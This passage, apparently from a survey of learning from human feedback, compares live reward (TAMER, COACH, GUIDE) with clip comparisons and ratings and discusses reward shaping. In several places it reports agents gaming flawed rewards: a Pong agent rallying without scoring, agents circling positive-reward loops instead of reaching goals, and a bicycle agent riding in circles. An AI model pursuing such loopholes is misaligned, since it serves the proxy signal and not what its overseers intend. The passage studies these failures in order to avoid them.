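The result fits this general conclusion better than it fits the idea that ratings follow the advantage. A dog that takes the detour for the third time is doing what it usually does, so its advantage should be about 0, but its ratings were clearly negative. The difference between the group that had seen the detour and the group that had seen the best route was also not statistically significant. People seem to have compared the dog's behaviour both with its past behaviour and with the route they wanted.

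### How COACH uses the signal

After feedback f on an action, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where α is the learning rate and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the action more likely. Dividing by the action's probability gives rare actions larger updates, which makes up for the agent trying them less often. There is no model of the rater, so old praise cannot go stale.

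For live use, COACH assumes a fixed feedback delay instead of a distribution of delays. With a delay of six steps, or 0.4 seconds in the example game, each signal applies to the action taken six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. If the weight falls by 10% per step, an action ten steps further back still gets 35% of the full weight. The rater can choose faster or slower decay, which helps if praise is sometimes for one shot and sometimes for a whole rally.

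MacGlashan and colleagues show that the basic rule leads to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals Q^π or the advantage. They concede that raters, who can't see inside the agent, can only estimate these values from its play. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the rater gives rewards, advantages or judgements of whether the action was the right one. They propose a variant, episodic COACH, and prove that it converges for all three, which is useful because designers rarely know in advance which kind of feedback a new rater will give.

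Deep COACH extends COACH to learn from raw images, as Deep TAMER did for TAMER. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes the additions that let it do this with few feedback signals. The researchers tested Deep COACH against COACH and Deep TAMER in the three-dimensional game Minecraft.

### What raters do in practice

In early studies, people eventually gave agents less feedback. Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online world LambdaMOO, learned from its users' rewards. *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that these rewards fell exponentially as Cobot's performance improved. Among the first Tetris raters, feedback per game rose until the third game and then dropped sharply, although the games stayed about as long. Most raters had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they did not think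 the agent could get any better.

Falling feedback on its own is therefore weak evidence that feedback reflects advantage. Raters may be comparing the agent with its past play, but they may also be satisfied, tired or out of ideas. The dog experiment is more useful because the feedback changed sign, which tiredness would not explain.

Raters also use the keys for purposes the designers did not intend. When Thomaz and Breazeal had people train an agent in a virtual kitchen by reward and punishment, people seemed to use the feedback as guidance, according to *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012). If a rater in the paddle game presses "good" to encourage the agent to move up for the next ball, all the methods above will wrongly credit whatever the paddle was doing before the press, because they attribute every signal to past behaviour.

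### What silence means

Most steps get no feedback. When the rater is silent, TAMER does not update its model, since the rater may have looked away or left. COACH doesn't change the policy either. But silence can be informative if the rater uses it consistently. SABL, a method by Loftin and colleagues, treats each signal as evidence about the behaviour the rater wants. MacGlashan and colleagues explain that SABL's model of the rater includes how often that person gives explicit praise or punishment, and that the algorithm can learn these rates.

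Suppose a rater praises 80% of good shots but punishes only 10% of bad ones. Silence then follows 20% of good shots and 90% of bad ones. If good and bad shots are equally common, a shot followed by silence has a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, chance of being bad. If the rater instead punishes 80% of bad shots and praises only 10% of good ones, a shot followed by silence has an 82% chance of being good. An algorithm that ignores silence loses this information, and one that assumes the wrong habit learns the opposite of what the rater meant. These calculations assume that the rater is still watching.

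### Getting more feedback

An obvious remedy for declining feedback is to encourage people to give more. Knox, Glass and colleagues tried this with Tetris and TAMER. They first told 27 people that they were teaching an agent and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording. Both groups gave feedback about equally often, and the agents performed about equally well, so people do not seem to give less feedback just because they know the agent is learning.

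In a second experiment, the agent deliberately played worse when the rater's feedback became less frequent. Across all raters, this had no significant effect on how often they gave feedback, and their agents learned less well than agents that always played their best. Among raters who had trained a competent agent, the misbehaving agent received more feedback than the ordinary one, but the difference was only marginally significant, with groups of 10 and 16 people. The researchers concluded that misbehaviour can increase feedback, but these results support this only weakly.

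Changing the display had a larger effect. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013), 51 people trained Tetris agents over a week. People who saw a graph of the agent's past scores gave 165% more feedback than people with the plain screen, and those who saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty about its moves gave 390% more. The final agents cleared an average of 927 lines per game with the plain screen, 1,242 with the score graph and 645 with the uncertainty graph. These differences were not statistically significant, and they don't support the idea that more feedback means a better agent. Li and colleagues suspect that people with the uncertainty graph were trying to shrink its bars instead of improving the agent's play.

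### Earlier impressions change the rating

What a rater has just seen can also shift their standards. Ramesh and colleagues tested this in six randomised trials with 900 people from Mechanical Turk, using Pong and two other Atari games. Participants rated recordings of whole games on a scale from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). Everyone rated a moderately good agent, but some had first watched a beginner and others an expert.

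In all three games, people who had watched the beginner rated the moderate agent higher than people who had seen only moderate play, and people who had watched the expert rated it lower. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. Showing the score in Pong did not remove the contrast effect, although the effect of having seen the expert was no longer statistically significant. When the moderate agent was 80% of the way through its training, and so looked much like the expert, the researchers found no significant effect.

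Participants in the trials gave one rating per game rather than live feedback, and nothing they did trained an agent. The same effect probably occurs in a live session, where the rater sees one attempt after another, but this experiment does not measure how strong it would be.

To estimate the damage, the researchers replaced the rater with a program that shrank the game's own rewards as the agent's best score rose. Agents trained on the shrunken rewards did up to 98% worse. In Breakout, the average score fell from 24.2 to 0.3 when the rewards shrank exponentially with each new record. But when the rewards shrank linearly, and only once, halfway through training, agents did better than with the true rewards in all four games tested. The effect therefore depends on how quickly and how often the standard shifts. The program applied the same multiplier to every reward at a given moment, whereas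 a person might become stricter about some shots and not others. Since the agents treated the signal as a reward, the 98% figure does not apply to TAMER or COACH.

### Continuous feedback: GUIDE

A more recent system, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), collects a rating at every step. Raters move the mouse over a window, and the pointer's position shows how well they think the agent is doing. This captures degrees of approval that two keys would miss. It also makes the delay easier to handle because the rater responds continuously, and the researchers used a single fixed delay for everyone. There are no periods without feedback, although when a rater looks away, the software presumably keeps recording the pointer's position as a rating.

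GUIDE treats the rating as a reward and adds it to whatever reward the task already provides:

reward at each step = rater's feedback + reward from the task

GUIDE adds the rater's feedback to the task's reward, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use the sum. Knox and Stone had argued that the two signals carry different information and should not be combined. Adding them also exposes GUIDE to the problem of fading praise, though the task's reward continues to favour success however strict the rater becomes.

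Training has two phases of 10 minutes each. In the first, the person rates the agent while a neural network learns to predict the ratings from the agent's states and actions. In the second, the network supplies the ratings, so the person can leave. The network is a reward model like those trained on comparisons, and its ratings continue to follow the standards the rater had during the first phase, even as the agent reaches situations the rater never saw.

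Fifty adults with no experience of the tasks or the algorithm took part. Earlier studies of live feedback had mostly used fewer than 10 people, often including the designers. The agents played a version of Bowling, searched a maze for treasure and chased an opponent through a maze. In the maze tasks, agents received a reward of 10 for success and lost 1 for every step, so an untrained agent had little to learn from until it happened to reach the target.

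With 10 minutes of human feedback, the agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than that of a reinforcement learning agent without it. The 30% is the best result, not the average over the three tasks. Both kinds of agent received the task's reward, so the agents with human feedback had more information to learn from. The result is good evidence that untrained people can speed up learning in tasks where success is rare at first. It is weaker evidence for tasks like producing attractive rallies in the example game, where no programmed reward exists to correct the rater's drifting standards.

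## Choosing between comparisons and live reward

Suppose a rater has one hour to give feedback to the ball-and-paddle agent. At 4 seconds per comparison, the middle of the range in the 2017 experiments, the rater can make about 900 comparisons. Each covers two clips of 1.5 seconds, so the rater judges 45 minutes of play. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) uses live scores that arrive every half second. At that rate, an hour produces 7,200 scores and covers all 60 minutes of play.

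### Why the counts mislead

Live reward produces eight times as many values as comparisons do, but most of the 7,200 values repeat the one before, because a rater's opinion of a rally rarely changes twice a second. If the rater forms a new opinion every five seconds, the hour contains only 720 separate judgements. Each may carry more information than a comparison, because a slider records how good the rater thinks the play is, while a choice between two clips carries about one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer.

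The counts also don't show which play the rater sees. The 45 minutes of clips can come from any part of a 926-hour training run, and the software can pick the pairs on which its reward models disagree. A live hour is one continuous stretch, about 0.1% of the run. If that hour comes at the start, the reward model learns only from the agent's early play. When its reward model was limited in this way, the 2017 Pong agent learned to keep rallies going without scoring.

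| | Comparing recorded clips | Live reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater's time | About 4 seconds per answer, at any time of day | The rater must watch while the agent plays |
| Information per minute | About 15 answers of roughly one bit each | 120 readings, finer but highly repetitive |
| Consistency | Each answer needs only a ranking of two clips | Scores depend on a standard that can shift |
| Delay before the agent benefits | Until the reward model has enough labels | Seconds, if feedback changes the policy directly |
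| Recorded pairs | Needed | Not needed |

With comparisons, the delay before learning starts can be long. In the Atari runs, raters compared 500 pairs before the agent started learning, which takes 33 minutes at 4 seconds each. A COACH agent would have started changing its play at the first feedback keypress.

The 2017 system collected comparisons throughout training in simulated games. Ji and Chen therefore overstate the difficulty for such games when they argue that comparisons are unsuitable for an agent that has to adapt on the fly, because someone must first store clips or run several copies of the agent in parallel. The main drawback is that the rater judges play that is already over, and the agent keeps following the old reward until the reward model is updated.

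Recordings also let researchers check the raters. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 crowd workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. For a simulated left turn in traffic, the researchers labelled 300 clips themselves and had five workers label 100 each under three sets of conditions. Accuracy rose when the workers saw five worked examples as well as the task description. It rose again, to 98% agreement with the researchers' own labels, when the researchers also discarded labels from workers who did badly on a small set of pairs with known answers. A live session is harder to check this way because the play is different each time.

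### The same behaviour, different scores

Ji and Chen suspected that people's standards shift while they watch an agent learn. A rater may reward an agent for exploring a maze at first, then penalise the same wandering later because the rater by then expects it to head for the treasure. To check, they used data from GUIDE, the system in which 50 people rated agents continuously with the mouse. Each person had given 5 minutes of feedback in Bowling and 10 minutes in each of two maze tasks, Find Treasure and Hide and Seek.

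Each score belongs to three consecutive screen images and the agent's actions. An image-recognition network turned these short stretches into lists of numbers, and the researchers plotted them so that similar stretches lay close together. Consistent raters would have given neighbouring points similar scores, but most raters did not, although the mismatch was less obvious in Bowling. The researchers also picked out pairs of nearly identical stretches at least 100 steps apart from one rater's sessions, and these had received very different scores.

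This is good evidence that a score does not depend only on those three images, but weaker evidence of drift. The rater had also seen the preceding seconds and may have been reacting to them. A wandering mouse or a slow reaction would produce the same pattern. To establish drift, the researchers would have to show that scores for the same behaviour moved in a consistent direction over time, and the plots don't test this.

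Drift would especially harm a model that predicts the scores directly, as GUIDE's does. Suppose the rater in the example game always prefers an attack to a safe return, but becomes stricter as the agent improves. The agent mostly plays safe early on and mostly attacks later. The figures are invented and use GUIDE's scale from −1 to 1.

| Shot | Early score | Late score | Average over all 10 shots |
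| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe return | 0.3 (9 shots) | −0.4 (1 shot) | 0.23 |
| Attack | 0.6 (1 shot) | −0.1 (9 shots) | −0.03 |

A model fitted to all the scores predicts the averages, so it rewards the safe return over the attack, even though the rater ranked the attack higher at both stages.

### Turning live scores into comparisons

Ji and Chen address this by comparing each score only with others from about the same moment. Their method, Pref-GUIDE Individual, takes ten consecutive readings, which span five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. In each pair, the stretch of play with the higher score counts as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, the pair counts as a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1 the margin is 0.1, so scores of 0.30 and 0.34 tie, while 0.30 and 0.60 give a preference. A reward model then learns from these pairs using the Bradley-Terry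 formula, as it would from a rater's own comparisons.

In the example above, every window that contained both shots would favour the attack, so the model would learn the right ranking. But behaviour can only be compared within the same five-second window. If the agent plays safe for ten minutes and then attacks for ten minutes, no pair compares the two styles directly.

Converting live scores to comparisons also makes the label count even less informative. An hour of scores, cut into separate five-second windows of ten readings each, would give 720 × 45 = 32,400 pairs. But the 45 labels in each window all follow from a single ranking of its ten readings. There are about 3.6 million possible rankings, so the 45 labels together carry at most 22 bits and do not represent 45 separate decisions by the rater.

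The conversion changes only the training that happens after the rater leaves. Ji and Chen started from copies of the GUIDE agents saved at the end of the human phase, then trained them for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze task. They reported results for all 50 raters and separately for the 15 with the highest scores on cognitive tests, because the GUIDE study had found that these people trained better agents.

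With the top 15 raters, the converted scores led to better agents than GUIDE's direct predictions in all three tasks. With all 50, the resulting agents did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Ji and Chen blame noisy feedback from the weaker raters. This is plausible, since when a rater moves the mouse carelessly, both the scores and the differences between them within a window are arbitrary. Removing either the five-second windows or the tie margin made the agents worse, though the researchers tested this only with the top 15.

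A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines the raters. It trains one reward model per person and uses all 50 models to compare the same pairs of stretches. It averages their votes into a label between 0 and 1, so a narrow majority counts for less than a unanimous vote, and trains a final reward model on these labels. Voting gave the best results with both groups of raters. In the two maze tasks, its agents also did better than agents trained on a reward that experts had programmed from distances and the area explored.

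Voting also uses far more human time. In a maze, a GUIDE agent learns from 10 minutes of one person's time, while the voting model draws on 500 minutes. To separate the effect of voting from the effect of extra data, Ji and Chen trained a single model on everyone's converted scores. This model did better than voting in Bowling but worse in both mazes. The extra data therefore cannot explain voting's whole advantage in the mazes, where the raters' scores had also looked least consistent. A majority vote that ignored the size of the majority did worse than the averaged votes.

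The raters in these experiments gave live scores by moving a mouse, and software later derived preferences from those scores, so no rater compared two clips. The results show that a reward model can make better use of live scores by treating them as local rankings, but not that an hour of explicit comparisons would have beaten an hour of live scoring. Testing that would require people to do both on the same task.

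### Comparisons against perfect scores

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues came closer to directly testing comparisons against scores, though a program provided the feedback instead of people. One version of their reward model learned to predict the true total reward of each clip, while the standard version learned from comparisons between clips.

On the simulated robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores, even though the scores were exact. The researchers think this is because the rewards varied widely in size, which made them hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires the model to tell which clip has more reward. On Atari, they had clipped the rewards, so the model effectively predicted only whether a reward was positive or negative. Results there varied by game, and neither version was consistently better.

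Inconsistent raters cannot explain the gap on the robot tasks, because the program giving the feedback never changed its standard. Comparisons can therefore be easier to learn from even when scores are perfect. But the test did not measure whether people compare more consistently than they score. Christiano and colleagues offer only their own experience of giving feedback as evidence that people do. They found the difference clearest on the robot tasks and on new behaviours like the backflip.

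"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" found that clips were more useful than single frames, and that longer clips taught the reward model significantly more per comparison but significantly less per frame. Clip length matters for live reward too. A live rater has watched the whole rally, but if the algorithm links each score to only three frames, the reward model has to predict the score without that context.

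### Rating one clip at a time

A rater can also score recorded clips one at a time, for example as bad, neutral or good, instead of comparing them. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested both methods with 20 non-experts. They gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, so a comparison took about 62% longer. For the simulated robot Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because many pairs looked almost the same.

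At these speeds, an hour gives about 840 ratings or 520 comparisons, well below the 900 in the budget above. But each comparison involves two clips, so the participants judged more clips a minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating (14.03). Ratings are therefore the better choice only if each one is worth more than half a comparison. A rating carries two bits of information if four grades are equally common, but very little if the rater gives nearly everything the same grade.

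Studies outside reinforcement learning are less favourable to ratings. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judged computer-generated gestures for speech. With comparisons, they finished each page about 6 seconds faster and agreed with each other more (0.77 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) found that people preferred the ranking produced by their comparisons to the rankings produced by their star ratings or free numerical scores. Comparing every possible pair took longest overall, but free scores took longest per question. Many participants also found it hard to settle on a scale for the free scores because they had to remember all their earlier ones. A person giving live reward with a slider has the same difficulty keeping to a scale, with less time to think.

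Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, make the strongest recent case for ratings. They point out that a rater must watch two clips to make a comparison, which yields only one bit of information. A comparison also cannot show that both clips are poor. If the agent misses the ball in both, the rater can only call it a tie, as they would for two brilliant rallies.

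Their method, R4, picks one clip from each grade and asks the reward model to predict their returns. It ranks the clips by these predictions and penalises the squared gap between each clip's rank and its grade:

loss = average over the clips of (predicted rank − grade)²

If three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. A correct ranking has a loss of 0. Ordinary ranks jump between whole numbers, so R4 uses a smoothed version so that the training algorithm can work out how to improve. The earlier rating-based method assigned each grade a range of returns and pushed every clip's return towards the middle of its range, which erased differences between clips with the same grade.

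R4 thus uses ratings much as Pref-GUIDE uses live scores. The loss depends only on the order of the ratings, so for clips of equal length they leave the same constant undetermined as comparisons do. But R4 ranks clips from the whole data set, while Pref-GUIDE only makes comparisons within five seconds. Ranking across the data set can show that a clip from the first minute was worse than one from the last, but it also exposes R4 to drift. Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4 finds exactly the reward functions that fit the ratings, assuming that the rater grades without error against a fixed standard. For training with continuing feedback, they let the grades change as the agent improves, so that poor clips are finely distinguished at first and later all get a single low grade.

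In the tests with continuing feedback, R4 learned faster than all four rival methods on three of six simulated robot tasks and reached higher final returns on four. Each method got the same number of answers, so a person would have had to watch twice as many clips for the three rivals that used comparisons. But a program, not a person, assigned the grades from the true reward, so these tests measure how efficiently the algorithms use clean labels and leave out the inconsistency in human grading that motivated comparisons.

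A separate study used ratings from eight people, who each graded 100 recorded clips in one or both of two tasks. R4 learned faster than the earlier rating-based method and reached higher returns in both tasks. Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody gave comparisons, so neither result shows that ratings are better or easier than comparisons. Participants used between 4 and 12 different grades, and some grades went to only one clip.

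People often gave different grades to clips with similar true rewards. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people value things the programmed reward leaves out. Ji and Chen saw a similar pattern in live scores and took it as inconsistency. Either explanation could be right, and a researcher could distinguish between them by showing the same person the same clip twice.

### Comparing groups of clips

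A rater can also give more feedback in the hour by comparing several clips at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a display that arranges all the recorded clips in a circular tree, with similar behaviour close together. The rater selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. In the example game, the rater might compare a group of six steep attacks with a group of four soft returns.

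That single answer could yield 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, but the software uses only six, the number of clips in the larger group. When the researchers tried all possible pairs, agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with the group display and 21 minutes with ordinary comparisons. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the group display, and 10.8% of those preferences contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for ordinary comparisons. Agents trained with the group display's preferences scored 60.9% higher on average, but the researchers do not claim statistical significance with only ten participants. Participants found the group display more efficient and more useful, but harder to use and more mentally demanding. The researchers recommend it for fewer than 200 clips per round.

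Again, the number of labels is a poor measure of what the agent learns. In simulations, interactive group comparison led to final returns 69.34% higher than ordinary pairwise comparison. But the simulated rater chose its groups using the true rewards, which gave it a better overview than a person would have. When the researchers gave each method the same number of preferences, groups picked by the algorithm did worse than ordinary pairs, and groups picked by the simulated rater did better, though not significantly. The algorithm's groups had mainly supplied more labels, while the rater's choices seem to have made each label more useful.

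### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons can be derived from scores but not the reverse, so feedback given as comparisons carries less information. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) ask how much harder learning becomes when this information is lost. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the feedback here consists of comparisons.

They prove that the disadvantage of using comparisons can be small if the algorithm is given the formula that converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference. Their procedure keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the rater's answers so far. When the agent needs a reward for a new clip, the procedure checks whether these functions give the clip roughly the same value. If they do, it uses that value. If not, the rater compares the clip with a fixed reference clip many times,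 and the procedure estimates the reward from the proportion of wins. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a clip that wins 73% of the time has a reward about 1 higher than the reference.

An agent trained with a reward model learned from comparisons needs no more experience than it would with ordinary rewards. The number of comparisons needed depends on how complicated the reward function is and does not grow with the length of training, which is a reason to use a reward model in long runs.

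The guarantee fails if the algorithm does not know the link between reward and preference, or if the rater always picks the better clip. In both cases, the best policy can be impossible to identify, as in the earlier gamble, where a perfectly consistent rater's choices could not show whether winning was worth the risk. One-sided comparisons are also inefficient. If the reference clip is far worse than the new one, the rater almost always picks the new one, and the proportion of wins is a poor measure of how much better it is. Under Bradley-Terry, the proportion changes about 16 times more slowly around a difference of 5 than around a difference of 2, and the paper's upper bound on the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this factor.

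People may not meet the theory's conditions. A person who sees the same two clips 20 times will probably remember the first answer, so the proportion of wins would be close to 0 or 100%. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own result that ranking K clips at once can, in theory, cut the number of questions by about a factor of K. The result relies on the rater judging copies of the same clips independently within one ranking, which the researchers consider improbable.

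Comparisons can also express circular preferences, which scores cannot. A rater may prefer a steep attack to a soft drop shot, the drop shot to a long rally, and the long rally to the attack. A slider would force the three kinds of play into an order that the rater does not hold. Experiments going back to 1969 have found circular preferences in people. Wang and colleagues show that, even with such preferences, an algorithm can aim for a policy, possibly a random mixture of behaviours, that the rater prefers to any alternative at least half the time.

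### Which form suits which task

Comparisons are the better choice for teaching the example agent to play attractive rallies, because no program can score attractiveness, the agent trains for hundreds of hours in a simulator, and a good shot fits in a short clip. The rater can work in several sittings and judge the agent's latest play each time. Comparisons are also safer with many untrained raters, since researchers can test the raters on clips with known answers and discard bad labels.

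Live reward is better when the agent has to improve during the session, as with a physical robot that cannot run faster than real time. If the rater must first spend half an hour labelling, the session may end before the robot changes its behaviour. Live reward works best with an attentive rater and a task that has few decisions, like Bowling, and the algorithm should still work when the rater gives less praise as the agent improves.

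Single-clip ratings make sense when most clips look alike, because comparisons were slowest there, or when the rater needs to rate every clip so far as poor. They are riskier when the rating is spread over several days or several raters, whose standards may differ.

If live scores have to guide the agent after the rater leaves, the Pref-GUIDE results support converting them to local comparisons, preferably with several raters, because conversion alone did not help in every task. A team could also combine the two methods by using live reward while the agent can barely hit the ball, then switching to comparisons once it can sustain a rally. The agent would get help immediately, and the later reward model would not depend on the standards the rater applied to a beginner. None of these experiments tested that sequence, so before adopting it, a team should compare it with using the same rater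 time for comparisons alone.

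## Rewarding progress without teaching the wrong goal

A beginner at the ball-and-paddle game misses most balls and almost never wins a point. A rater who waited for a winning shot would have nothing to praise for a long time, so most people would start by praising every ball the agent returns. Researchers call this reward shaping, adding reward for intermediate progress so that the agent learns sooner. It can help a great deal, but it can also give the agent a reason never to finish the task.

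### Two tasks where it helped

Human labels did better than expected in two of the 2017 tasks, and Christiano and colleagues think reward shaping explains both results. One task was Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to learn to walk. The researchers asked the raters to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and agents trained on these labels did significantly better than agents trained on the program's labels. The programmed reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but this bonus was less useful than the raters' preference.

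The other was the racing game Enduro, in which the agent has to overtake other cars. An agent that presses buttons at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the true reward gives it little to learn from. The program's labels had the same drawback because they followed the true reward. Human raters tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards overtaking, so the agent could get useful reward before it had passed any cars. The agent trained on human labels did about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm, which learns from the game's own reward.

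The researchers did not test either explanation separately, and each human result comes from a single run. In Ant, the helpful idea came from the researchers' instructions, so Enduro is better evidence that raters reward progress without being told to.

Partial progress can also become a goal in itself. The same researchers labelled about 1,300 pairs of Enduro clips to teach an agent to keep level with other cars, and it learned to stay almost exactly alongside them for much of the game. They intended this, but a rater who wanted to teach overtaking and rewarded the agent for getting close to other cars could produce the same behaviour by accident.

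### A rally that never ends

Suppose the rater in the example game gives +1 for every ball the agent returns and +10 for a winning shot. Each rally is one episode, so the reward stops when the point is over. A whole shot counts as one action, and both players are good enough to keep the ball in play forever. An agent that only ever returns the ball gets

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

This equals 10 when γ is 0.9. With any higher discount factor, an endless rally is worth more than an immediate winner.

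| Discount factor per shot | Winner now | Ten returns, then a winner | Endless rally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | **10** | 5.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 18.6 | **100** |

At γ = 0.99, the agent would prefer a winning shot only if its reward were more than 100, and at γ = 1 no finite reward would be enough. The rater only meant the +1 to help a beginner. But an agent that looks far ahead now loses more reward than it gains by hitting a winning shot, because the shot stops the +1s.

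The threshold of 0.9 applies to the discount factor per shot. The 2017 Atari agents used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, at 15 steps a second. If the agent hits the ball every two seconds, 30 steps pass between shots, and the discount factor per shot is 0.99³⁰, or 0.74. An endless rally is worth only 3.8 at that rate, so the agent tries to hit a winning shot. With these rewards, the endless rally becomes the better choice once the discount factor per step exceeds about 0.9965.

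Programmers have made the same mistake. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

### How often raters create such loops

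In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) define a "positive circuit" as a loop that the agent can repeat forever, earning positive reward each time. They expected human feedback to create many such loops because people praise more than they punish. In a study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone found the same bias in older data from Tetris and Mountain Car. Of 46 raters, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, but their raters still gave them more praise than punishment.

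In one experiment, researchers took reward models from 19 people who had trained a Mountain Car agent, and used each model to train new agents with different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car still in the valley after 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents had learned to maximise their reward, and generally collected more of it than agents that reached the goal. Each of the five agents the researchers watched at γ = 1 kept repeating roughly the same circuit. However, the 19 people had trained an agent that considered only immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to one that also considered future reward.

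A second experiment dealt with this by having people train the far-sighted agents themselves. Mechanical Turk workers taught a simulated robot to find water on a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The final data covered 42 workers, each assigned one of five discount factors from 0 to 1. As the discount factor rose, fewer robots reached the water all five times. Compared with a discount factor of 0, the drop was statistically significant at 0.9 and 1, but not at 0.7. At every discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received more praise relative to punishment than the ones that did. Of the 42 final reward models, 35 contained a positive circuit.

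Raters adapted somewhat. At γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than praise, and one person in the 0.9 group said the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. Even so, 10 of the 14 raters in the two groups with the highest discount factors gave rewards that contained a positive circuit.

Giving only punishment would remove positive circuits, but Knox and Stone reject this approach because it works only if every possible ending is a success. In the example game, punishing every shot would act like the negative constant per step, which made losing quickly the best policy.

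### What a short-sighted agent gives up

An agent with a discount factor of 0, such as TAMER's, can't have this problem. It compares +1 for a return with +10 for a winner, and plays the winner whenever it can. Other early methods for learning from human reward also discounted heavily, mostly with factors between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas factors below 0.9 are rare when the reward is programmed. Knox and Stone first pointed out this pattern, and found a good reason for it in their experiments.

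The disadvantage is that the rater has to look ahead for the agent. When no winning shot is available, the agent has no reason to pull the opponent out of position unless the rater praises that shot more than a safe return. The agent also learns which shots to play without learning what they are for, so if the opponent changes tactics, it has no goal to base a new plan on.

### Letting the task continue

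Knox and Stone also tried a continuing version of the grid task. When the robot reached the water, its goal, it went straight back to the start and could keep earning reward, so reaching the goal no longer ended the reward.

The robot used VI-TAMER, an algorithm that combines TAMER's model of the rater, Ĥ, with a planner. Every 20 milliseconds, the planner goes through all 30 cells and updates the value of each:

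V(s) ← maximum over actions a of [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(next state)]

The robot moves about every 800 milliseconds, so the planner makes about 40 passes per move. This keeps the robot's behaviour close to the best possible for the current reward model. If the robot still avoids the water, the researchers can be fairly sure that the cause is the reward rather than the planning.

In the final data from 107 raters, robots in the continuing task did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. Knox and Stone describe the result at 0.99 as the first known success in training a far-sighted agent from live human reward.

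The far-sighted robots had also learned more about the purpose of the task. The researchers started the robots that had reached the water five times from ten different cells off the best route. Of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten cells. When the researchers blocked the best route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. This supports training with a high γ, although the robots may also have explored different parts of the grid during training.

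In the example game, the equivalent is to let the agent's reward continue from one rally to the next. If the agent needs four returns to set up each winner, a five-shot rally earns 4 + 10 = 14, or 2.8 per shot, while returning the ball forever earns 1 per shot. This works only if finishing the rally earns more per shot than prolonging it. If the rater gives a winner the same +1 as any other return, the agent still has no reason to win.

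### When the agent cannot plan over the whole task

VI-TAMER can update every cell because there are only 30 and it can predict where each move leads. The ball-and-paddle game has far too many states to update them all. Most learning algorithms mainly update states close to the agent's current one, so Knox and Stone tested aVI-TAMER, a version that plans by simulating paths of up to 40 steps from the robot's current cell.

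Performance dropped sharply even though the task still continued after the goal. The median robot took 250 moves to first reach the water, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. The researchers suspect that praise caused this too. Every cell starts with a value of 0, so after a little praise, the cells around the robot have higher values than cells the planner has not examined. The robot stays near the cells with higher values, and the rater never gets a chance to praise the moves that lead to the water. Distant cells often still had a value of 0, which fits this explanation. A high initial value for unexplored cells would encourage exploration, but if it were too high, the robot would seem to ignore its rater for a long time.

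With aVI-TAMER, the agent no longer performed clearly better on the continuing grid task than on the episodic one. In Mountain Car, where the agent also updated mainly nearby states, making the task continuing helped at discount factors of 0.3 and above, though performance still fell as the factor rose above 0.7.

In a final experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit near the start. In the episodic version, robots with the weaker planner reached the water ten times more often than robots with the stronger one. They suggest that the weaker planner was less likely to find the loops in a flawed reward. The two groups had only 14 and 16 raters, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that improving the learning algorithm can make a shaping error worse. For practical applications, Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning until researchers solve the problem of local updates.

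### Shaping that cancels around a loop

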